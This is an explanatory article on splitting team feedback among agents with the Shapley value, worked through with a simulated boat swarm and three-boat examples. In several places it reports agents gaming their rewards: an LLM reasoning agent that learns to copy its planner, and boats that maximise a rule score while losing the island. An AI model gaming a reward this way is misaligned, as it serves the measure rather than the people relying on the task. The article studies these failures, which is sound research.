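# Dividing human feedback on a team among its agents with the Shapley value, and whether the axioms hold for learned, partially observed policies

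## How a team of agents learns from human feedback

Multi-agent reinforcement learning from human feedback trains several programs to work as a team when nobody can write a formula for good teamwork but a person can recognise it. The person watches the team and judges how well it did. A learning algorithm then adjusts the programs to behave more as they did in the runs the person preferred.

In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues simulated a swarm of five small crewless boats guarding an island against five intruders. If an evaluator watches recordings of two runs and says the second was better, that verdict is a single bit of information about five boats, each of which made up to 300 steering decisions per run. One boat may have earned the improvement, or two may have earned it while a third made things worse. The Shapley value, a rule from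 cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it, is one way to turn the verdict into a separate score for each boat. Whether it is a good way depends on how the boats learn.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Murphy (2024) describes the basic loop in *Reinforcement Learning*, in which an agent picks an action, the environment returns a new observation, and the agent updates its internal state and picks again. The agent picks actions using a rule called the policy. For a boat, the policy is a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs a probability for each steering command.

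A reward is a number attached to a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode (one complete run), usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The value function gives the average return from a given situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. Nobody knows this function in advance, so many methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate it.

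A common family of methods, policy gradients, puts these pieces together in one line. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the full version; leaving out the discounting, it amounts to

change in the policy = step size × (G − b) × (the direction that makes the chosen action more likely)

Here G is the return that followed the action and b is a baseline, typically the critic's estimate. The action becomes more probable if G is higher than b and less probable if it is lower. As long as b does not depend on the action, subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. The formula does not show why the return was high. With one agent this is tolerable, because the return depends only on that agent's actions and chance.

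### Several agents, one reward

The standard model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Its parts, for the boats, are:

- the agents, here five boats;
- the states, each a complete description of the scene at one moment, with the position, speed and heading of all ten vessels;
- the actions open to each agent, say turn left, hold course or turn right;
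- the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each next state is, given the present one and what all the boats do;
- one reward function, which attaches a single number to a state and the team's combined action;
- the observations each agent can receive, for instance the vessels within 1.5 km of it;
- the observation probabilities, meaning how likely each observation is after a given combined action and the state it led to;
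- a horizon (the length of an episode) or a discount factor.

The agents share a single reward, which makes the problem cooperative, but their separate observations make it hard. A boat cannot observe the state directly, so its policy works from its own history of observations and actions. For example, an intruder that moved behind the island ten seconds ago still matters, although no sensor detects it now. Amato notes that policies which react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory.

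The number of possible histories grows quickly. With only two possible observations, three steering commands and three time steps, a boat could have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories, and choosing one command for each gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Five boats would have about 5 × 10¹⁶ combinations of policies. Real tasks are far bigger, so people train networks on samples of experience instead of searching through every team policy for the best one.

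Most of that training is centralised. In a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the full state and every boat's actions, provided that each boat can later act on its own observations alone. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes the main policy-gradient form, in which one critic estimates the value of the whole team's actions and the algorithm uses that estimate to update a separate policy for each agent. The boats don't need the critic after training.

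Even a critic that has full information produces only one number for the team. In the simplest version of this scheme, all five boats receive the same G − b.

### Who earned it

A shared reward can train an agent to be idle. Suppose the team's reward is 1 if no intruder reaches the island and 0 otherwise, and the critic predicts 0.6. In one episode, boat 5 drifts while the other four stop every intruder. The return is 1, so every boat receives +0.4, and boat 5 becomes more likely to drift. In the next episode, boat 5 chases an intruder and stops it, but boat 2 misses another. The return is 0, so every boat receives −0.6, and boat 5 becomes less likely to chase.

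The credit assignment problem is working out which agent's actions caused a shared result. In the example, the other four boats' luck mostly cancels out over thousands of episodes, because it falls on boat 5's good and bad decisions alike. But each added boat brings more luck unrelated to boat 5, so the algorithm needs more episodes to average it out.

Even with averaging, an agent can learn to do nothing because its unpractised attempts hurt the team. Say the other four hold the island in 80% of episodes when boat 5 drifts, but in only 60% when it chases, because it gets in their way. If it does each half the time, the average is 0.7, so relative to that average drifting earns +0.1 and chasing −0.1. With practice, boat 5 might raise the team's success rate to 95%, but the reward discourages that practice. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever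 and colleagues, 2017) calls this the "lazy agent" problem. In its example, a two-player football team is rewarded for goals, and the weaker player learns not to shoot because the result is worse on average when it does. Better credit assignment gives limited help. Subtracting the 0.8 that the other four reach by themselves gives a cleaner signal, with 0 for drifting and −0.2 for chasing, but drifting still earns more until boat 5 improves.

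Lazy agents have since appeared in teams of language models. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a pair in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning, trained on a single reward for the final answer. They measured the influence of an agent's step by blocking the model's attention to it and checking how much the next output changed. Both agents had real influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less and often just summarised or copied the planner. The pair's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.0 to 74.4. The training formula also encouraged laziness because it divided by the number of turns, which favoured short exchanges, and lazy exchanges are short. Removing that term reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it.

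*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) criticizes training with a shared final reward because it updates all agents as if they had contributed equally. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, still lists this kind of free-riding as an open problem.

Credit must be divided among time steps as well as among agents. If the only reward comes at the end, we have to decide which of the 300 steps deserved it. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats these as separate problems, since a learned reward can spread the final result over the steps of an episode and still send every agent the same signal at each step. The Shapley value, applied to boats, divides credit among agents.

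### Turning comparisons into a score

So far somebody has defined the reward as a number, but the evaluator on the island supplied a comparison instead. The usual method for turning comparisons into rewards goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip in each pair. A network, the reward model, learned to give each step a number so that the preferred clips had higher totals. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the agent on those numbers, and people compared new clips of its behavior. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and the method needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

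The link between totals and answers is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives the first run a total of R₁ and the second a total of R₂, then

P(the evaluator prefers the second) = exp(R₂) / (exp(R₂) + exp(R₁))

With R₂ = 2 and R₁ = 1, the model gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 that the evaluator will pick the second run. Training lowers a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. If the evaluator picked the second run, the penalty is 0.31 and training changes the scores little. If the evaluator picked the first, the penalty is 1.31 and training moves the two totals closer together, perhaps even reversing their order.

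The formula uses only the difference between the totals. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired evaluator can press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. This assumption lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

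For a team, the two clips being compared are two runs of all the agents together. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models on such pairs and found that the learned reward was concentrated in a few sharp spikes. To smooth it, they added a penalty on jumps between neighbouring time steps. The spikes are not surprising, because the comparisons constrain only the total reward of each run. A model can rank every total correctly while attaching the reward to the wrong second of the run or to the movements of the wrong boat.

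The formula also assumes that an evaluator adds up the reward in each run and compares the sums, with some noise. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which regret predicted human choices better. Regret measures how far the decisions in a run fell short of the best ones available. An evaluator who judges by regret may prefer a well-steered run that ended badly to a careless one in which the intruders happened to miss the island. That answer will introduce an error into a reward model built on sums.

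### Where the axioms could fail

A coalition is any subset of the team, from no boats to all five, so a team of five boats has 32 coalitions. The score the team would get if only the boats in coalition S took part is v(S). The Shapley value takes the table of all 32 scores and returns one credit for each boat. It is the only rule that meets four conditions for every such table: the credits add up to the full team's score minus the score with no boats (efficiency), boats that add the same amount to every coalition get equal credit (symmetry), a boat that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero credit (the dummy axiom), and each boat's credit for the sum of two tables is the sum of its credits for the two tables (additivity).

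This is a theorem that holds for any table, even one filled with random numbers, so no experiment can refute it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which divides a team's score among language-model agents in this way, calls the division fair because it satisfies symmetry, dummy and efficiency. That follows if the table describes the agents accurately, but it may be inaccurate in several places.

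The evaluator watched only the full team, so the comparisons give direct evidence about only one of the 32 entries. The others usually come from the reward model's scores for behaviour that nobody judged. Filling in the entry for boats 1, 2 and 4 also requires deciding what happens to boats 3 and 5. They could be removed, drift, or follow a default course, and each choice gives a different number. The remaining three learned to steer among five, so they may do badly as a trio for reasons that have little to do with what the missing two contributed. What each boat can observe also changes when others leave. Finally, each training update changes the policies, so a table computed before the update describes the old ones.

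Suppose boat 5 drifts north of the island in every run and contributes nothing. By chance, most of the runs the evaluator preferred had a boat to the north, and the reward model learned to score that pattern higher. Every coalition therefore scores higher with boat 5 in it, so even an exact Shapley value gives boat 5 positive credit, and training rewards it for drifting. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, which requires zero credit only for an agent that adds nothing to any coalition's score.

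## The Shapley value and its axioms, worked through for three boats

We can work out the whole division by hand for three boats, A, B and C. In this example, an evaluator scores every possible group as follows.

| Boats taking part | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 2 |
| B | 2 |
| C | −1 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 1 |
| A, B and C | 4 |

The numbers in this example are made up, but the events they score are based on three things Kim and colleagues checked in their swarm: whether a boat stays inside its designated area, whether two boats cross paths in a risky way, and whether each boat takes a different attacker. A and B each earn 2 points alone. C leaves its area and loses 1. When A and B are both out, they cross paths and lose 2 points, so together they score 2, the same as either alone. With all three out, every attacker has a boat on it, which is worth 3 points.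 Kim and colleagues labelled individual boats as good or poor and never divided a team score, so the credits below are not their results.

### From scores to credits

A cooperative game is a set N of n players and a function v, the characteristic function, which assigns a number v(S) to each coalition S. The table above is such a function. By convention, v(∅), the score with nobody taking part, is 0. If an unguarded island had a nonzero score, we could subtract that score from every entry without changing the differences between entries.

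Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, took v(S) to be the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. That definition suits people who bargain. It assumes that players lose little by carrying out threats against a coalition, measure their gains on one scale, and can transfer those gains to each other. Boats missing from a group make no threats, and a single evaluator's score is already on one scale. Boats don't transfer points to each other, but a boat's credit is only a number used in its training update, so there is no bargaining and v(S) is the group's score.

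Suppose the boats join one at a time. A boat's marginal contribution is the change in the score when it joins. If the order is A, B, C, A raises the score from 0 to 2, B leaves it at 2 and C raises it to 4. A boat's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all possible orders, with every order equally likely.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
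| A, C, B | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In symbols, with Pᵢ for the set of players who joined before player i:

φᵢ(v) = average over all n! orders of [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

Some orders repeat the same comparison. C joins A and B in the first row and again in the third, and it makes no difference which of them came first. Grouping the repeats gives the other common form of the formula:

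φᵢ(v) = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factorials count orders. The members of S can arrive before i in |S|! ways, and everyone else can arrive after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. With three boats, the weight is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each single boat and 1/3 for joining both of the others. For C this gives

(1/3)(−1) + (1/6)(−1) + (1/6)(−1) + (1/3)(2) = 0

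and for A

(1/3)(2) + (1/6)(0) + (1/6)(2) + (1/3)(3) = 2

The number of coalitions doubles with each boat added, which makes the exact calculation expensive for large teams.

### Why the axioms leave only one rule

Averaging over joining orders sounds reasonable, but so do other averages. The usual argument for this one runs in the opposite direction: write down what a division should satisfy, then find out which rules qualify. *A value for n-person games* (2009), the online reprint of Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper, derives the value from three axioms. Most later accounts split one of them in two, which gives the four conditions introduced earlier. In symbols they are:

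- Efficiency: φ₁(v) + … + φₙ(v) = v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Additivity: φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w), where v + w is the game whose score for each coalition is v(S) + w(S).

The boats' credits satisfy the axioms. In every row of the joining table, the gains from adding each boat in turn add up to 4, so the average gains do too. A and B are symmetric because they score the same alone and the same with C, and each gets 2.

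Showing that no other rule complies takes some building blocks. For any coalition T, the unanimity game u_T has a score of 1 when all of T is present and 0 otherwise. Every game is a sum of these blocks, each multiplied by a number that the economist John Harsanyi called the dividend of T in 1959. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, gives the formulas. The dividend of a single player is its own score. For a pair, subtract what the two members score alone:

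d(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) = 2 − 2 − 2 = −2

For all three boats, subtract everything the smaller groups already account for:

d(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) = 4 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 3

The pairs AC and BC have dividends of zero. The other dividends are 2 for A, 2 for B, −1 for C, −2 for AB and 3 for ABC, which match the story used to build the table.

In the block for AB, the score is −2 if A and B are both out and 0 otherwise. C adds nothing to any coalition, so by the dummy axiom it gets zero. A and B are symmetric, so they get equal credit. By efficiency the credits add up to −2, so A and B get −1 each. By the same reasoning, in the block for any coalition T, the members of T share the dividend equally and the other boats get zero. By additivity, each boat's credit in the whole game must be the sum of its credits in the blocks.

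| Dividend | Total | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C (left its area) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| AB (crossed paths) | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| ABC (covered all attackers) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

There was no choice at any step, so at most one rule can satisfy all four axioms. The average over joining orders satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does.

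Shapley's 1953 theorem covered superadditive games, in which two separate groups never score more apart than they do together. Boats A and B break that condition, because v(A) + v(B) = 4 and v(AB) = 2. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (Dubey, 1975) proved the theorem for all games, and any team whose members can get in each other's way needs that version. Dubey also showed that Shapley's axioms do not determine a unique rule if the rule has to work only on games where every coalition scores 0 or 1 and adding a player never turns a 1 into a 0. The sum of two such games usually contains a 2, which takes it outside the class, so additivity excludes very little. Dubey restored uniqueness by changing one axiom. An evaluator who only passes or fails each group might well produce a game of this kind, but a rule that has to satisfy the original axioms for every possible game must still be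 the Shapley value.

### Doing without additivity

Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, considers additivity the axiom with the least ethical content, a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple. This looks like a weak spot, since the proof above depends completely on additivity and it isn't obvious why a fair division of one game should have anything to do with the division of another.

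Young showed that the value does not depend on assuming it. The idea appeared in a working paper, Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, and the journal version followed in 1985. It keeps efficiency and symmetry and replaces the other two axioms with strong monotonicity:

if v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) for every S without i, then φᵢ(v) ≥ φᵢ(w)

If a player adds at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, its credit in the first game must be at least as high. The Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property. The property implies that a player whose marginal contributions are identical in two games gets identical credit in both, which is the only part of the property the proof needs.

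To find C's credit, we first remove the blocks that C does not belong to: A's 2, B's 2 and the −2 for AB. This doesn't change C's credit, because C still adds the same amount to each coalition. The smaller game that remains has a −1 for C and a 3 for all three boats, for a total of 2. A's and B's marginal contributions in this game do not depend on the −1, so we can remove it without changing their credits. Only the 3 is then left, the boats are interchangeable, and each gets 1. A and B therefore also get 1 each in the game with the −1, and efficiency leaves C with 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The argument never adds up credits from separate games. Young's proof for the general case also removes blocks, but it needs some extra care because the 1982 paper allows only superadditive games.

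Strong monotonicity arguably suits training better than additivity, because it limits how credit can change from one game to the next, and every policy update creates a new game. If C adds at least as much as before to every group, its credit cannot fall. This condition is demanding, however, because a boat can easily improve in one group while getting worse in another.

### Null players and dummies

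Serrano uses "dummy" for a null player, one who adds nothing to any coalition, and the dummy axiom above does the same. In stricter usage, a dummy is any player who adds exactly its own score v({i}) to every coalition it joins, so a null player is a dummy whose own score is zero.

If the full team scored 1 instead of 4, C would lower the score by 1 point whichever boats it joined, so it would be a dummy in the strict sense. The Shapley value would then give it −1, its own score. In the actual table, C is neither a dummy nor a null player. It lowers the score by 1 point when it is alone, with A or with B, but raises it by 2 when it joins both.

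C nevertheless has a credit of zero. The dummy axiom allows this, because it requires a null player to get zero but does not require a player with zero credit to be null. According to Dehez, a player is null if and only if every coalition containing it has a dividend of zero. C belongs to coalitions with dividends of −1 and 3, so it is not null, but its shares of those dividends sum to zero. Someone who sees only the credits cannot distinguish C from a null player.

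### Leave-one-out credit and the Banzhaf value

Two other rules use the same marginal contributions with different weights. Leave-one-out credit, which reinforcement learning researchers often call a difference reward, uses only boat i's marginal contribution to the rest of the team, v(N) − v(N without i). The Banzhaf value is the plain average of the boat's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other boats. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) groups rules of this type as probabilistic values, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1.

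| Rule | Weight for joining nobody | Weight for joining each single boat | Weight for joining both others | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 3.25 |

The rules differ on whether C helped. Leave-one-out counts only the situation in which C is useful, so C's credit is 2. Banzhaf gives the three situations in which C does harm a combined weight of 3/4, compared with 2/3 under Shapley, which is enough to make C's credit negative.

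Leave-one-out credit gives each member of a coalition the whole dividend instead of a share. It therefore counts the 3 for covering the attackers three times and the −2 for crossing paths twice, which raises the total from 4 to 4 + 6 − 2 = 8. The Banzhaf value gives each member half of a pair's dividend and a quarter of a three-boat dividend. The three boats together therefore receive only 2.25 of the 3 points for covering the attackers, which leaves 0.75 points unassigned.

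*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) has another example with three agents. Alone, the agents produce 4, 4 and 1, any pair produces 3 more than its members do separately, and the whole team produces 14. The Shapley credits are 5.667, 5.667 and 2.667, while the leave-one-out credits are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. Garrido-Merchán calls this excess the general pattern, because leave-one-out credit double counts what agents achieve only by working together. That holds for agents who complement each other, but when agents duplicate each other, their leave-one-out credits add up to less than the team's score. If only boats A and B go out, the team scores 2, and it would still score 2 if either one stayed behind. Both therefore get a leave-one-out credit of zero, while the Shapley value gives them 1 each.

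The Banzhaf total can be too high as well as too low. Suppose any two of three boats can hold the island, so that a group of two or three scores 1 and a smaller group scores 0. Each boat raises the score from 0 to 1 in two of the four coalitions it could join, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2. The three credits add up to 1.5, though the team scores only 1. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found that dividing blame with Banzhaf weights can likewise give the agents more blame in total than there was loss to explain. The even weights do have an advantage when the scores are noisy, which matters once a reward model supplies them.

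### Dividends and the three kinds of feedback

Kim and colleagues sort what an evaluator might criticise into three levels. Intra-agent feedback concerns one boat's conduct, such as obeying movement limits or staying in its area. Inter-agent feedback concerns interactions, such as avoiding collisions and keeping formation. Intra-team feedback (they also write "inter-team") concerns strategy, such as which boat responds to which attacker. The levels help the evaluator organise observations and do not affect the learning algorithm.

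Dividends can represent the levels of feedback in the calculation. One-boat dividends would correspond to intra-agent feedback, two-boat dividends to inter-agent feedback, and larger ones to intra-team feedback. This is an interpretation of Kim and colleagues' scheme, since they do not make the connection themselves. On this reading, the three boats' credits divide as follows.

| Level | A | B | C | Sum |
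|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-agent (one-boat dividends) | 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Inter-agent (two-boat dividends) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Intra-team (three-boat dividend) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Credit | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

C's breach of its area appears as −1 in the top row but is cancelled out in the bottom one. An algorithm that receives only the total gets a zero for C, which doesn't show that C did one thing wrong and another right. Additivity is useful for reporting, though it has little to recommend it as a principle of fairness. It allows the rows to be listed separately, since each is the Shapley value of a smaller game and the rows add up to the credits of the full game. It also lets the designer change the weight of a row without redoing the whole calculation. If breaches of the area should count double, C's top-row entry becomes −2 and its credit becomes −1, while nothing changes for A and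 B.

The levels match the dividends here because C leaves its area whether or not anyone else is out. If C instead behaved well alone and strayed only when A was nearby, the penalty would be in the AC dividend and A would bear half of it, although an evaluator would still describe the fault as C's own conduct. We can infer from a dividend's coalition which boats must be present for an effect to appear, but not what kind of behaviour caused it.

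A safer way to keep the levels apart is to ask for a score for each of the three criteria and divide each score separately. By additivity, the three sets of credits add up to the credits for the combined score. A would still share the straying penalty, but the penalty would appear under the right criterion.

### What the axioms leave open

The theorem proves that the Shapley value is the only division that satisfies the axioms. Calling it "the fair division" also assumes that fairness requires those axioms, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

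The dummy axiom is the one that people most often dispute. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games*, object that it makes productive contribution the only ground for a share. Someone might also have a claim through need or simply through belonging to the group, and under this axiom a person who is unable to contribute gets nothing. Dividing the total equally satisfies the other three axioms and gives each boat 1.33. The authors replace the dummy axiom with a weaker condition. Suppose two games have the same total and a player is null in both. Adding either one to an existing game must then change that player's payment by the same amount, though not necessarily by zero. With efficiency, symmetry and linearity (additivity plus the requirement that multiplying all scores by a number multiplies the credits by it), this leaves a whole family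 of rules:

credit = α × (equal share) + (1 − α) × (Shapley value), for any number α

With α = 1/2, A and B get 1.67 each and C gets 0.67. The solidarity value, which Nowak and Radzik proposed in 1994, replaces a player's marginal contribution to a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all the coalition's members. Under this rule, A and B get 1.64 each and C gets 0.72.

This objection is strong when the players are people. But boats have no needs, and shared rewards make agents lazy by rewarding idle boats, so in training the dummy axiom is probably the easiest of the four to defend.

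Symmetry causes more trouble for boats. A and B each lose 1 point for crossing paths, but perhaps B was holding its course and A cut across it. The table of scores shows only that the score drops when both are out, and A and B are identical with respect to the scores. Besner notes that Harsanyi's argument for equal shares justifies the Shapley value only under certain assumptions, including that each coalition guarantees a payment on top of whatever its members receive from other coalitions. Dehez surveys rules that divide dividends unequally, including weighted versions of the Shapley value, which Shapley considered in 1953. If A took the whole −2, the credits would be 1, 3 and 0, which still add up to 4. But somebody would have to say which boat was at fault, and an evaluator who can do that is already giving feedback on individual boats.

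Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the full team's score, regardless of whether the team should have sent all three boats. Serrano points out that when a game is not superadditive, the full team need not be the best arrangement. If the three boats together scored 1, their credits would have to add up to 1, even though A alone scores 2.

None of the axioms concerns learning, either. They don't guarantee a property we would want, that a boat's credit goes up when it changes its policy in a way that helps the team. Triantafyllou and colleagues showed that the Shapley value lacks a version of this property, which they call performance monotonicity. When they used it to divide blame for a team's shortfall from the best achievable return, an agent could receive more blame after switching to a policy that raised the team's return.

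The same thing can happen to C. Suppose it learns a policy that covers the attackers better when both other boats are present, raising the team's score from 4 to 5. Without both, it strays further than before and loses 3 points instead of 1, so v(C) falls to −3, and v(AC) and v(BC) fall to −1. The new Shapley credits are 3 for A, 3 for B and −1 for C. C's credit fell from 0 to −1 even though its new policy improved the team's score. Young's monotonicity condition still holds, because C now adds less to three of the four groups it could join. But if the three boats always sail together, those smaller groups never occur, and the drop in credit discourages a change that the evaluator liked.

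Leave-one-out credit gives the correct result in this case. C's credit rises from 2 to 3, as much as the team's score, because v(AB) does not depend on what C does. Garrido-Merchán proves that, for difference rewards in general, an agent's credit and the team's score change by the same amount when that agent changes its action and the others keep theirs.

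## Choosing what to ask the evaluator: the whole team or each agent

All of these rules start from a score for every group of boats. Those group scores are unnecessary if the evaluator judges each boat separately, as Kim and colleagues had evaluators do with their swarm. This needs far less computation than a Shapley value, but the resulting scores are hard to check against any of the four axioms.

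### Labelling each boat as good or poor

The simulation covers a square of sea 3.4 km across, with an island of 120 m radius in the middle. Five defending boats start 200 m from the centre, evenly spaced, and five attackers start at random points 1.65 to 1.9 km out. The attackers head straight for the island at 35 knots without dodging, so they arrive in about a minute and a half. The defenders travel at only 25 knots, so a defender can't catch an attacker that has passed it and has to be in the right place beforehand. It detects only the positions and headings of vessels within 1.5 km, and it can wear down an attacker that comes within 150 m. Once a second it picks a heading 11.25 degrees to the left or right of its current one, or holds its course. It can't control its speed.

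Kim and colleagues first trained the five defending boats on a hand-written reward, most of which the boats shared. The resulting policy protected the island in 85.3% of episodes. They then used feedback to change how the boats defended it, testing one rule for each level of feedback: staying in the area, not crossing paths, and taking one attacker each, matched by distance.

For each episode, the evaluator marks some boats as poor, and the rest count as good. In the experiments, the evaluator was a script rather than a person. ChatGPT wrote the script, which applied fixed rules to the log of each episode. This is the "LLM evaluator" mentioned in the abstract, though the language model only wrote the code. The experiments therefore show that a network can recover rules that somebody had already written down. They don't test whether it can learn judgements that nobody can write down, which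 are the reason for using feedback.

The reward model learns by comparing every good boat in an episode with every poor one. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the scores of two boats instead of the totals of two runs, and adds up the penalties for all the pairs. An episode with three good boats and two poor ones supplies six comparisons. If all five boats are good or all five are poor, there are no pairs to compare, so the model learns nothing from an episode in which the whole team misbehaves.

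A boat's score depends on its own run and on the runs of the others. The model combines a graph network, which treats the vessels as points and passes information between them, with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. It produces each score once, at the end of the episode. During fine-tuning, each boat receives the original reward plus its score multiplied by a weight, λ. The boats learn separately, using independent proximal policy optimisation, for 10 million steps, a tenth of the number in the original training.

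| | Stay in the area | Don't cross paths | One boat per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy, team-level labels | 99.9% | 80.6% | 84.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy, agent-level labels | 99.9% | 99.3% | 94.7% |
| Preference satisfied before fine-tuning | 67.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Preference satisfied after | 72.4% | 45.0% | 59.9% |
| Island held before | 85.3% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Island held after | 84.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% |

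Agent-level labels didn't help with the simplest rule but helped a lot with the two that involve several boats. Part of the advantage may come from having more comparisons to train on. Each reward model trained on 10,000 episodes, but one episode can supply six comparisons between boats, while one comparison between teams requires two episodes. Kim and colleagues dropped the team-level model before fine-tuning because of its poor accuracy, so the experiments don't show whether agent-level labels also lead to better teams.

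Fine-tuning produced gains of 5 to 8 percentage points, measured with the same script that had supplied the labels. The boats also became better at holding the island under two of the rules. The learned scores for those rules correlated positively with the original reward (0.31 for not crossing paths and 0.20 for matching attackers), while the scores for staying in the area correlated negatively (−0.22). This is consistent with some preferences happening to help with the task. But the fine-tuned policies weren't compared with one trained for another 10 million steps on the original reward alone, so some of the improvement may come from extra training.

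With the weight λ at 5 or below, the boats followed the rules better and held the island about as often as before. At 25 and above, they held it in 0% of episodes, whether the rule was to stay in the area or to match attackers. Their score kept rising on the area rule, which they can obey perfectly even while every attacker lands. Their score for matching attackers rose and then fell.

Kim and colleagues also flipped a share of the labels at random. With 10% wrong, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% for crossing paths and from 94.7% to 91.0% for matching attackers, and it stayed at 99.0% for the area rule. These results suggest that occasional careless mistakes do little harm. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as always blaming the boat nearest the trouble, and random flips don't imitate those.

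Agent-level labels still require someone to divide the credit, but they move that decision from the learning algorithm to the evaluator. If two boats go after the same attacker, the script must pick the one that should have gone elsewhere. These labels suit faults that an observer can attribute to one boat, and are much less convincing when the fault lies in a combination of reasonable decisions.

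### The missing total and the missing zero

Suppose the model learned scores equal to the Shapley credits of the three-boat game, 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Scores of 12, 12 and 10 would fit the labels just as well, and so would −1, −1 and −3, because the loss uses only differences between boats in the same episode. The three sets add up to 4, 34 and −5. We can't check which sum satisfies efficiency, because the labels include neither the full team's score nor the score with no boats.

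The dummy axiom can't be established either, for a similar reason. A script can mark a drifting boat as poor, which ranks it below the good boats, but the axiom requires its score to be zero, and the ranking doesn't determine where zero is.

The added constant can differ between episodes, since the loss only compares boats within the same episode. The labels don't rule out a model that gives all five boats 5 extra points whenever they bunch together, though a trained network might not do this. Fine-tuning with such a model would reward bunching, although the evaluator never approved of it.

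A constant that is the same in every episode can also do harm, because the fine-tuning formula multiplies the final score by 0.99 for every step of the episode. Ten extra points are worth 3.7 after 100 steps and 0.5 after 300. A positive constant therefore encourages the boats to finish early, and a negative one encourages them to prolong the episode.

The size of the differences is also partly arbitrary. If the labels are perfectly consistent, widening the gap between good and poor boats always lowers the penalty, which falls from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.007 at a gap of 5. The scores could grow without limit, so their size depends on when training stops and how the network is built. Tuning λ partly compensates for this.

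The symmetry axiom concerns what two boats add to every group, but the labels cover only the full team, so we can't test the axiom from them. We can still check whether two boats that behave alike get the same score, because score differences within an episode are defined. This is a useful test of the model, but it is a different condition from the axiom.

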